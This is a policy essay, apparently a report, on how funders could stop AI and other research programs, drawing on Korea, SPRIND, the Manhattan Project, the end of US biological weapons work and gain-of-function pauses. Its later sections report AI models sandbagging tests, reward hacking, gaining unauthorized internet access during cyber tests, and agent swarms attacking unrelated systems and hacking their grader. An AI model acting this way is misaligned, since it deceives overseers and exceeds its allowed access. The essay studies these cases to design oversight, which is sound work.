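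An informal decision is also riskier in a ministry than in a small agency whose director understands the work. The conversation that saved £18 million could equally have ended a good project because three people had lost interest. The program has also changed its goal. Ammann, its current director, writes that an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified safeguards has become less likely, so the program now aims to make society more resilient. The new goal may be better, but nobody can say whether the program would have met the original one.

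### SPRIND's stages and the Genesis Mission's deadlines

SPRIND's contest has a formal review between stages but no common test. To enter, each team had to propose an approach promising at least a tenfold improvement in one important measure, such as energy use, the amount of data needed or the ability to keep learning (SPRIND's *Ten Teams Selected for Next Frontier AI* (2026)). The ten winners work on subjects as different as robots and live streams of sensor data. A general index like Korea's would compare them poorly, so the jury has to judge each team's progress towards its own goal.

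SPRIND sensibly keeps most of the money until after the first review, when the jury can stop at least four teams. The first stage costs at most €30 million, about a quarter of the total, compared with €48 million for the second and €46.5 million for the third. Because SPRIND has promised places to "up to" six teams in the second stage and three in the third, it can also choose fewer if the results are poor. But its announcement sets no minimum result for advancing, so teams have to guess whether a modest success will be enough.

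The tenfold promise could serve as that minimum, but only if SPRIND specifies what the improvement is measured against. Suppose ordinary methods become three times more energy-efficient each year. After two years they would be nine times better, and a team that had delivered its tenfold improvement over a 2026 model would have almost no advantage. A team could also cut its energy use tenfold by building a model that makes far more mistakes. SPRIND could guard against both problems by comparing each team with the best ordinary method on the day of the review, and by setting a minimum standard for everything the team did not promise to improve.

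The US Genesis Mission has deadlines without such reviews. President Trump's executive order of November 2025 gave the energy secretary 270 days to try to demonstrate a first working version of the mission's shared platform on at least one national challenge, and requires the secretary to report to the president every year. But the order sets no consequence for a missed deadline or a poor report, and the work depends on funding from Congress. Congress can therefore end the mission whatever its results, as it did with the Super Collider. The order also requires a yearly update of the list of challenges, which would be a good time to drop any that are going badly if the department had criteria for doing so.

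### Choosing a target that will last

A fixed performance target goes out of date as the best models improve. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. In September 2026, it reported that the best model's score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the best score would rise about 23 points over the roughly 20 months between the start of Korea's first project and February 2027, when the ministry picks its finalists. If the ministry had set its target at the best model's score in June 2025, a team could reach it exactly and still deliver a model 20 months out of date.

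A percentage of the leader's score avoids this, but its meaning depends on where the scale starts, which is arbitrary for Epoch's index. Suppose the best model scores 170. A target of 95 percent would be 161.5, which is 8.5 points lower, or about seven months behind at the recent pace. If Epoch subtracted 100 from every score, the leader would have 70 and the target would be 66.5, which allows a lag of only three months. A funder can avoid this problem by stating the target as a delay, for example by requiring the national model to match what the world's best model could do nine months earlier.

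The funder can use a fixed target to test whether the team has done what it promised and a relative target to test whether the country still needs the result, with a date for each.

Suppose a program starts when the world's best model scores 160, and its team promises to be within 10 points of the frontier two years later. The funder expects the frontier to rise 14 points a year, to 188, so it sets a fixed target of 178 and a relative target of no more than 10 points behind the leader. If the frontier instead rises 20 points a year, it will reach 200. A team at 180 will have met the fixed target but be 20 points behind, and the funder should ask whether the country still needs the model. If the frontier rises only 7 points a year, it will reach 174. A team at 170 will have missed the fixed target but be only 4 points behind the leader, and stopping it automatically would probably be a false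 kill.

It therefore makes sense to stop automatically only when the team misses both targets, and to hold a termination review when it misses one. This makes false kills less likely, but it also gives a failing team two ways to avoid an automatic stop, so the funder should not make both targets easy. The rule should also specify in advance what happens if the organization that runs the index changes its tests or stops publishing it, because a team about to fail will have reason to dispute any replacement.

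The same approach would help with gaming. The funder could use a public index to track the progress of leading models, but base the decision to stop on unseen questions, which the leading foreign models would also answer on the same day. A team that had trained for the public index would then gain little, and the comparison would not depend on what another company had chosen to measure. However, outsiders could not check the questions until after the review. Publishing them immediately afterwards would let critics find mistakes, though the funder would need to write a new set for the next round.

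## Has a government ever stopped its own research because it was dangerous?

None of the AI programs described so far has ended any work because it was dangerous, so the evidence has to come from other fields. At least three times, the United States has had to decide whether to stop dangerous research. It kept building the atomic bomb after the original reason for building it no longer applied, gave up biological weapons, and paused experiments that make certain viruses more dangerous.

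### The atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project began in 1942, largely because scientists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In November 1944 an Allied intelligence team reached Strasbourg and found a German physicist's papers, which showed that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. A continued-need criterion tied to the German threat would have ended the project then, or at least started a review, but nobody had written one. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted further proof. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the project tested its first bomb that July.

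By then the bomb had other purposes. Two months before the discovery in Strasbourg, Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed that they might use it against Japan. *Rotblat Account*, by Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who worked at the Los Alamos laboratory, describes a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said the real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then American allies. Rotblat wrote this down 40 years later and did not vouch for the exact words. But if he was right, the project gained new purposes before it lost its original one, so it always had a justification. A rule could have required a fresh decision whenever the purpose changed, though wartime leaders would probably have approved the bomb for use against Japan anyway.

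Rotblat asked to leave the Manhattan Project once he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, he was the only scientist who left for moral reasons. His departure changed nothing, partly because the project employed more than 100,000 people and could easily replace him. He had no say in whether the work continued.

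Secrecy also kept Rotblat's colleagues from learning why he left. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos had a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat showed that agents had invented much of it. The chief conceded that the file was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to discuss why he was leaving. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

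Rotblat had talked to other scientists about why they stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work, and these scientists wanted to postpone any debate about its use until after the test. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Those who waited for the test had three weeks to debate the bomb's use before the bombing of Hiroshima. The day after the test, Leo Szilard and about 70 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb until Japan had refused published surrender terms, but he probably never saw it.

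Officials had another reason to finish the bomb. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed war mobilization, warned Roosevelt that spending was approaching $2 billion with no assurance of a weapon, and that Congress would investigate harshly if the project failed. He suggested a review by outside scientists, because even eminent scientists might continue a project rather than admit its failure. He was worried about wasted money, and the reviewers would not have considered whether the bomb was too dangerous to build.

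Scientists on the Manhattan Project took one danger seriously enough to consider stopping. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who led the work in Chicago, later told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped if the chance had been above about three in a million. Buck did not publish this until 1959, and Hans Bethe, who worked on the calculations, insisted that the physics ruled out such a fire. If Compton did have such a threshold, it was easy to accept, since no country could gain from a weapon that destroyed everyone.

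### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons program on 25 November 1969. By then it had "finally reached fruition" after 25 years of work, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology.

The pressure for a decision came mostly from concern about chemical weapons. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near an Army test site in Utah after a nerve agent trial, and protesters objected to the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. In spring 1969 Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, asked for a review of both chemical and biological weapons. The White House ordered one that included the State Department, the intelligence agencies and the president's science advisers. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, wanted to keep the option of offensive weapons. Laird was prepared to give it up,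 and the president made the final decision.

Nixon's advisers doubted that biological weapons had much military value. Field trials in the Pacific had suggested that the weapons could work over very large areas, but a disease takes days to disable anyone, and a change of wind can carry it to the wrong people. The United States also already had nuclear weapons, which were a more reliable threat and could deter a biological attack.

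The risk that biological weapons would spread to other countries was another reason to stop the research. These weapons are cheap compared with nuclear ones, so American research could show poorer countries how to build a weapon of mass destruction they could afford. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, had argued this for years. The program was dangerous to the United States even if no germ ever escaped from a laboratory, because success would reduce the advantage the country already had.

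In July 1969 Britain had proposed a treaty banning biological weapons. By supporting it, Nixon could also answer some of the criticism of American conduct in Vietnam without giving up tear gas or herbicides there.

The decision allowed research on defenses, such as vaccines, to continue. This exemption is hard to police, because a laboratory that tests a vaccine needs the germ it protects against. The announcement also did not mention toxins, the poisons that some living things produce, so the Army could classify a toxin as a chemical and continue making it. Nixon closed this loophole in February 1970. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* gives the credit to Meselson, an adviser, which is probably too generous, since government officials had also reviewed the question.

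The United States destroyed its stockpile over the next three years. Nixon turned much of the main laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, over to cancer research, so some of its buildings and staff no longer depended on weapons work. But in 1975 Senate investigators revealed that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people, despite the president's order.

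The Soviet Union cheated on a far larger scale. It signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly expanded its own program to employ tens of thousands of people. The treaty did not provide for inspections. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible.

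The diplomatic gain was therefore smaller than it had seemed. But the military argument for stopping did not depend on Soviet honesty, because the United States could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons. AI developers often object that a rival would continue if they stopped. That objection is weakest when, as in this case, stopping would be right even if the rival continued.

### The pause on virus experiments

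In 2011 scientists altered a bird flu virus, H5N1, so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for human infection. The natural virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between people. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies* (Epstein, 2025) recounts that 39 researchers then voluntarily paused such work for about a year. In 2013 the US health department began requiring a special review before it funded similar experiments.

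The government's own pause followed a series of accidents in 2014. Federal laboratories shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild flu sample with H5N1. None of these accidents came from an experiment to make a virus more dangerous, but they showed that even the best-equipped laboratories could lose control of pathogens they already held.

On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better able to spread between them through the air. According to NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014), the head of an agency could exempt research that was "urgently necessary to protect public health or national security." Epstein points out that the word "urgently" excluded important work that could wait.

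The pause halted 21 projects, ten of which later received exemptions, five on influenza and five on MERS, according to TheBlaze (2017). Exempting nearly half of the projects could mean that exemptions were too easy to get, or it could mean that the pause covered too much. For example, MERS researchers had adapted the virus to mice to test treatments, which made it more harmful to a mammal but not necessarily more dangerous to people.

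The pause had no end date and was to last until the government adopted a new policy, which took 38 months. Officials held two public symposia, paid a contractor for a 1,000-page analysis of risks and benefits, and asked an advisory board for recommendations. The health department published its new review process on 19 December 2017, and the NIH removed the pause the same day, according to its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). Other departments had to write their own process before they could fund such work, but none did, so the pause stayed in force for them.

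### A review with little to review

Under the new process, a panel from across the health department examined any proposal likely to create a highly contagious and highly lethal pathogen. It applied eight criteria, including whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question. Another criterion, which Epstein calls the "No Blue Sky" principle, was whether the new pathogen was a credible source of a future pandemic. If a pathogen is very unlikely to arise outside a laboratory, it could cause a pandemic mainly by escaping from one, so learning to fight it has little value.

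Critics doubted that the criteria would stop much research. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who favored stricter control, said in CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* that scientists could always pass the test of whether a safer method exists by asking a narrow enough question. If they ask whether one strain can easily evolve to spread between ferrets, only the dangerous experiment will give a certain answer. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University objected that the process exempted surveillance work, even though a new strain is no less dangerous when made for surveillance. He would have liked to see the process working before the pause ended.

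The department reviewed only four proposals in seven years. It approved two that the pause had frozen, after changes to reduce their risks, funded the safer parts of a third, and rejected the fourth. These decisions suggest the reviewers were willing to reject research. But in a survey of biosafety professionals that Epstein cites, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create pathogens of this kind. Many of them may have misunderstood the definition. If not, most of the relevant research never reached the reviewers, because the agency that wanted to fund a project also decided whether to refer it.

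One grant had its own written stopping condition. The NIH was funding work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China that combined parts of different bat coronaviruses. It decided that the pause did not cover this work, but required the researchers to stop and report if any combined virus grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original. In 2021 the NIH said that EcoHealth Alliance, the American organization that held the grant, had failed to report such growth promptly. EcoHealth replied that it had included the result in its 2018 progress report and that the NIH had not objected. (The NIH says the viruses in this project were too different from the one behind COVID-19 to have produced it.) The condition had a clear measure and threshold, but it relied on the grant holder to report a result that would stop its own work, and on officials to notice the report.

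### From a pause to a ban

The government wrote a broader policy in 2024, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. In an executive order the day before, President Trump told agencies to end funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The deadline passed without a new policy, Reason (2025) reported that September.

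Meanwhile the NIH had to apply the order's definition to existing grants. Its infectious disease staff listed the projects that might meet the definition, then removed those they judged not to be dangerous. The agency's second-in-command, Matthew Memoli, ordered the staff to submit the full list for suspension, according to an NIH statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. The NIH called the staff's assessment inappropriate. But suspending every doubtful project is a sensible precaution only if a quick review follows, and no review process existed.

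The NIH suspended more than 40 awards. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among them and reported that Memoli had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. Tuberculosis is common, usually curable, and spreads far more slowly than flu, so many of these suspensions were probably false kills. In July 2025, the American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2025) protested on behalf of 40 organizations that the suspensions made the country more vulnerable to infectious disease.

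The U.S. government issued the new rules on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research with a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as a pathogen that spreads more easily or the return of an extinct one, if the result could seriously harm society. Research that only might produce such an outcome needs a review by a single independent body. Researchers who find that their work may now fall under the ban must stop at once and tell the funder within 24 hours. If they fail to report it, they can lose their grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years.

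These rules come closer to a complete kill criterion than the 2014 pause did, but they are still weak on measurement because researchers have to judge in advance how likely an outcome is and how harmful it would be. Lipsitch said the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive," according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. *Discerning dangerous gain of function* (2026) notes that researchers and NIH staff have reportedly struggled to apply the order's similar criteria consistently. Researchers also make the first assessment of their own proposals, although each year the review body may audit up to a quarter of those they declare harmless. The ban does not cover purely computational work, including software that designs new pathogens, unless the work involves a foreign organization or country on the government's list of concerns.

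Agencies had until 18 October 2026 to create the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance. In early December it was still unclear whether they had done either. The 2025 suspensions remain in force until both exist, so if an agency misses its deadline, the projects stay stopped and the delay hurts the researchers.

### When stopping is easier

The government stopped work it could do without. Biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, and the program had cost roughly $700 million over a quarter of a century. The virus pause affected 21 projects of the tens of thousands the NIH funds. The bomb project cost almost three times as much as the biological weapons program in only a few years, and its leaders thought it could decide a war. A frontier AI program expected to bring military and economic power is much more like the bomb project. Its funder could probably enforce a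 safety criterion more easily against one training run or one dangerous ability than against the whole program, much as the NIH stopped particular experiments while continuing to fund virology.

In both stops, accidents in neighboring work influenced the decision more than any measurement of the program's own danger. Nerve agent that killed sheep helped stop germ warfare research, and mislaid smallpox helped stop engineered flu research, though neither accident had much to do with the work that was stopped. An AI program could face a similar reaction after an accident at another laboratory. If it has no safety criteria of its own by then, officials will have to improvise a definition of dangerous work, as the NIH did in 2025 when it suspended many tuberculosis projects.

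Three selected American cases cannot establish a general rule. They also leave out unpublicized stops, such as a laboratory director refusing to approve an experiment. Danger was never the only consideration in these cases. Nixon might have kept biological weapons if they had been more useful, and officials could exempt the work they considered most urgent from the virus pause.

The Soviet program suggests that low military value is not enough to make a government stop. The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons, and so had much the same reason as the United States to regard biological weapons as unnecessary, yet it expanded its program after the United States had stopped. South Africa shows that a government can give up even its most powerful weapons. In 1990, President F. W. de Klerk ordered the destruction of the six nuclear bombs the country had built, and it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation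 Treaty the following year. But when he gave the order, South Africa had already withdrawn its troops from the war in Angola and he was trying to end the country's isolation, so South Africa needed the bombs much less than when it built them.

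## What could a safety criterion for a frontier AI program measure?

A funder who wants to stop an AI program if it becomes dangerous has to decide what happens when the evidence is unclear. Under a danger trigger, the program continues until a test shows that its model has a dangerous ability or behaves dangerously. Under an assurance trigger, the program stops unless its team can make a safety case. The two rules differ most when testers find nothing:

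| Evidence at the review | Danger trigger | Assurance trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Testers find a dangerous ability | Stop | Stop, unless the team can show that its safeguards contain it |
| Testers find nothing, and the team can show that they would have | Continue | Continue |
| Testers find nothing, and nobody knows whether they would have | Continue | Stop |
| Testers have not finished | Continue | Stop |

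### How each trigger fails

A danger trigger misses whatever the tests do not detect. Suppose one model in ten has a particular dangerous ability. Testers detect it in 80 percent of the models that have it and wrongly report it in 5 percent of those that don't. A clean result lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10 percent to 2.3 percent. To get that chance below 0.5 percent, the testers would have to detect about 96 percent of dangerous models. They can estimate their detection rate by testing models in which colleagues have planted flaws, but planted flaws may be easier to find than flaws that develop by accident.

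Hastings-Woodhouse warns of sandbagging, in which a model recognizes a test and deliberately does badly on it. A model that hides an ability from one test will probably hide it from similar tests, so running more of them may add little evidence that the ability is absent.

An assurance trigger protects against dangers that the tests miss, but it may stop every program. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that nobody can yet build a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025. If review results were independent, a team with a 70 percent chance of passing each review would have only a 24 percent chance of passing four in a row. In practice, the results would probably not be independent, because a team that cannot explain its model at one review is likely to have the same problem at the next.

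If a flagship program fails every review, the minister will soon start granting waivers, and the team will learn to work on the waiver request instead of the safety case. A rule that stops the program when decent tests find danger would then protect people better than the stricter rule that requires a safety case.

### Reports, pauses and checkpoints

Hastings-Woodhouse combines both triggers in her 2025 proposal for a US government AGI project. Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and also whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list or effective compute had grown by a set multiple. Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. When she wrote, OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase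 and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. A 64-fold increase would lead to six, three and two rounds of tests, respectively.

The gap she wants between the reporting and stopping thresholds should depend on how fast the model improves. Suppose a project must stop when its model scores 80 on a test of a dangerous ability, and scores rise by at most 10 points between tests. If teams have to report any score of 70 or more, the leaders will get at least one warning before the score reaches 80. But she notes that abilities can appear suddenly, and a jump from 65 to 85 would give them no advance warning.

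Many existing tests measure abilities far below the level that could cause a catastrophe. A low score on such a test is reassuring, but a high score does not show that a model is dangerous, so these tests make poor stopping rules. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to develop "limit evals", expensive tests of whether a model could enable large-scale harm, such as by guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon. She is unsure whether researchers can develop reliable tests in time, and says the project should pause if there is clear evidence that they can't. This condition turns her danger trigger into an assurance trigger whenever the tests are not good enough.

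One proposal would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run immediately by contacting a designated colleague, who would carry out the halt. This colleague would not interact with the model while on duty, in case it had become persuasive enough to talk them out of stopping it. Within about an hour, the employee might have to justify the halt to the project's compliance and risk teams. If they found the concern credible, it would go to the board and a senior official within several more hours. Longer pauses would need more senior approval, and the board would make the final decision.

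Toyota has a similar rule that lets any worker stop the production line by pulling a cord. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that a saboteur could abuse the power, and offers a weaker version in which staff request a pause and specialists quickly review the request. But short pauses are cheap. If the $1.7 billion training run in the earlier hypothetical program lasted 100 days, it would cost about $700,000 an hour. Twenty mistaken pauses of an hour each would waste about $14 million, less than 1 percent of the run's cost.

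Her assurance trigger applies at checkpoints. These could include the start and end of pre-training, the main phase in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The team would also face checkpoints before using the model inside the project and before giving it access to more systems, data or computing power. At each checkpoint, the team would present a safety case that included an emergency plan, and a separate risk team would estimate the probability of each kind of disaster. The project could proceed only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

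A supermajority rule for approval stops the project when experts disagree. Suppose each member of a five-person board has an 80 percent chance of approving a safe model and a 40 percent chance of approving a dangerous one, and the members vote independently. If three votes are enough, the board approves 94 percent of safe models and 32 percent of dangerous ones. If approval requires four votes, those figures fall to 74 and 9 percent, but only 30 percent of safe models would pass four checkpoints without a delay.

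Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the project to measure whether safety research is keeping up. It would track problems such as deception and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how people score a model's work). If methods for reducing these problems worked just as well on larger models, that would be evidence that control was feasible. If each new model needed a new fix, the project could stop before it built something it could not control.

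Her proposal specifies who decides and what happens if there is no agreement, but leaves most of the measures and thresholds to later research. She thinks convincing safety cases may not exist by the time the project could train very advanced models, so she expects pauses and wants the project to accept them. A pause does not end a program, so a funder who wanted a kill criterion could add that a team loses its remaining tranches if it can't make its safety case within 12 months.

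### What current assessments can show

Anthropic's published assessments give an idea of how strong a safety case can be today. One part of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The company argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm, and that severe misalignment it has missed is very unlikely. It also argues that its safeguards would probably limit many kinds of harm. It lists ways this argument could fail, such as models recognizing tests more often than the company believes or gaining abilities suddenly as they grow.

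Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated a similar risk "very low, but not fully negligible" in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Writing for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They broadly agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have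 vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

The models would therefore have passed a danger trigger and probably failed an assurance trigger on the same evidence. A minister could have quoted the reviewers' agreement that the risk was low to justify continuing, or their opinion of the report to justify stopping. The team must also repeat the argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited for every more capable model, and eventually it will no longer be true.

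A threshold can be hard to apply even when everyone agrees on what to measure. Anthropic tracks how much AI speeds up its own research, because models that help build their successors could improve faster than people can supervise them. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

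*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, its central estimate of the speedup was just below 2x. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2x. METR calculated 1.97x from one of Anthropic's indicators.

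Suppose a funder had set the threshold at a doubling of research speed. The uncertain measurement would have triggered a rule to stop unless the team could show that the speed had less than doubled, but not a rule to stop once AI had demonstrably doubled it. The funder should therefore decide in advance whether an uncertain measurement stops the program. Outsiders could not determine whether the speed had doubled because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers, and a national program would have similar reasons for secrecy.

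A funder could also count dangerous incidents, but the count depends on how thoroughly people search. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some others. In August the company found a fourth case among the missed transcripts while assembling material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A rule that stopped a program at the fourth known incident would have let this one continue until August.

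A safety case can also be wrong. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers, the automatic filters that block dangerous requests. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and it retroactively raised its rating of one kind of chemical and biological risk. A board that had approved a model because of those filters would have relied on protection that was partly missing.

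A model's behavior can be a warning sign before its abilities are dangerous. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes such a case at OpenAI in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader that judged their performance. Nobody was hurt and the damage was minimal, but he fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet. A criterion based on attempts to get around controls would have caught this incident, which a criterion based on damage would have missed.

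A more capable model may be better at recognizing when it is being tested. Evidence that supported the safety case for one model may therefore be too weak for the next, even if the team repeats every test.

Given these difficulties, a funder could use a danger trigger throughout the program and an assurance trigger only at a few large steps, such as the start of the biggest training run. To keep the assurance trigger from stopping every program, the funder can list in advance the claims the team must support and the evidence each one requires. For example, the team might have to show that its monitoring catches 95 percent of the harmful actions that outside testers attempt with the model, though this would not prove the model safe. With such a list, the team would know what to work on, and a minister who granted a waiver would have to say which claim had failed.

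### The pause that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic once had an assurance trigger. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set capability levels and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

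Anthropic's commitment to pause always had gaps. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying that its safety levels "implicitly" required the company to pause training if its safety procedures fell behind. As Hastings-Woodhouse wrote in 2025, the policy also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a less cautious company was overtaking it. Anthropic had not yet defined which abilities would put a model at the fourth safety level, although it expected to reach that level within two years.

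Anthropic dropped the commitment on 24 February 2026, telling Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports the company's argument that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* says that a board member preferred flexible responses to the company tying itself to the mast. The phrase refers to Odysseus, who wanted his crew to bind him because he knew he would be unable to resist the Sirens, and a kill criterion similarly commits a program in advance to stopping when it might otherwise be unable to resist continuing.

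Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the pause with regular risk reports, outside reviews, a safety roadmap and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Anthropic (2026) said the changes would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. METR's reviews show that outsiders can learn a great deal from such reports, but publishing a risk does not oblige anyone to stop.

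According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company thought it had broken its word, and some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth much. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns on AI safety, later listed the change among reasons to doubt the company. Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility, and listed safety decisions that had cost it money, such as strong safeguards against biological misuse and a delayed model release (exchange reprinted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026).

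Anthropic's promise to pause was worth having mainly because competitors, which already existed in 2023, would make it tempting to continue. The company may still be right that pausing alone would have achieved little. The promise's central weakness was that the company could rewrite it. Anthropic lists three further versions of the policy between April and May 2026, and its August report describes new thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons. Some of these revisions may have been improvements, but a series of reasonable updates can hide how far a program has moved from its original limit, as the Defense Department's revised cost baselines show. A public funder can put its criterion in a contract or a law that the laboratory cannot change by itself.

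In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This statement of intent has no measure, threshold or date.

### Would a state stop while its rivals continued?

Governments can make the same argument as Anthropic. Its chief executive, Amodei, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. American policy has leaned the same way. In September 2026, President Trump told AI companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves, according to Basu's (2026) summary in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Six companies signed a White House accord on safety practices that day, but its commitments are voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should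 Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it.

Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a single national project could apply the same thresholds to all frontier work in the country, so no domestic competitor could gain by ignoring them. Foreign rivals would remain, and the case for continuing would depend on how they would respond to a halt.

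Suppose a careful country's program has a 2 percent chance of causing a global disaster and its rival's has a 5 percent chance. If the careful country stops, the risk is 5 percent. If both continue, the chance of at least one disaster is 6.9 percent. Continuing reduces the risk only if it makes the rival give up or take more care. To break even by persuading the rival to give up, the careful country would need at least a 39 percent chance of success. The calculation leaves out what a rival might do with a system that worked, such as threatening its neighbors, and people who fear that more than an accident will still have a reason to continue.

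The rivalry objection is weaker for a program that trails. South Korea's frontier program aims to match China's best open models, so pausing it would not give anyone the lead. The government would give up some independence from foreign suppliers, which matters but is a much smaller loss than giving up the lead.

The objection also assumes that a government knows how close its rivals are. The Manhattan Project continued after its leaders learned that Germany had no bomb, and Hastings-Woodhouse says some of the project's scientists later blamed its lack of caution on inflated estimates of foreign progress. She wants a separate office to track rivals, because the people building the system could exaggerate a foreign threat to justify going faster.

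One reply is to make the stop depend on the rival's position. For example, a program that fails a safety test might have to pause for as long as it leads its rival by at least six months, or about 7 points at the recent pace on Epoch AI's index. This condition removes the fear of falling behind, but a program with an eight-month lead would have to pause for only about two months, whether or not it had fixed the problem. If the rival adopted the same rule, it would never have to stop while it was behind. The program would also have a reason to understate its lead.

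A partial stop is easier to enforce because the program gives up less. Amodei proposes that companies in democratic countries agree, with government support, to limit the pace of progress while they continue to train models. His November essay adds speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Hastings-Woodhouse similarly wants a fixed limit on how much a project's own models may speed up its research. If the models made research 30 times faster, people might need to spend at least 30 times as many hours on oversight. A government could forbid using a model to build its successor and still use it for medicine or defense. But the dangerous model would still exist, and someone could steal it.

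A slowdown is useful only if researchers have useful work to do during it. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about how powerful ones might go wrong. He now believes an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. His company sells those models, so he has an interest in a plan that lets it keep training them, but his point is still useful for drafting a rule. A partial stop should come with a list of work the team must finish before the stop ends, because otherwise the team may just wait for it to end.

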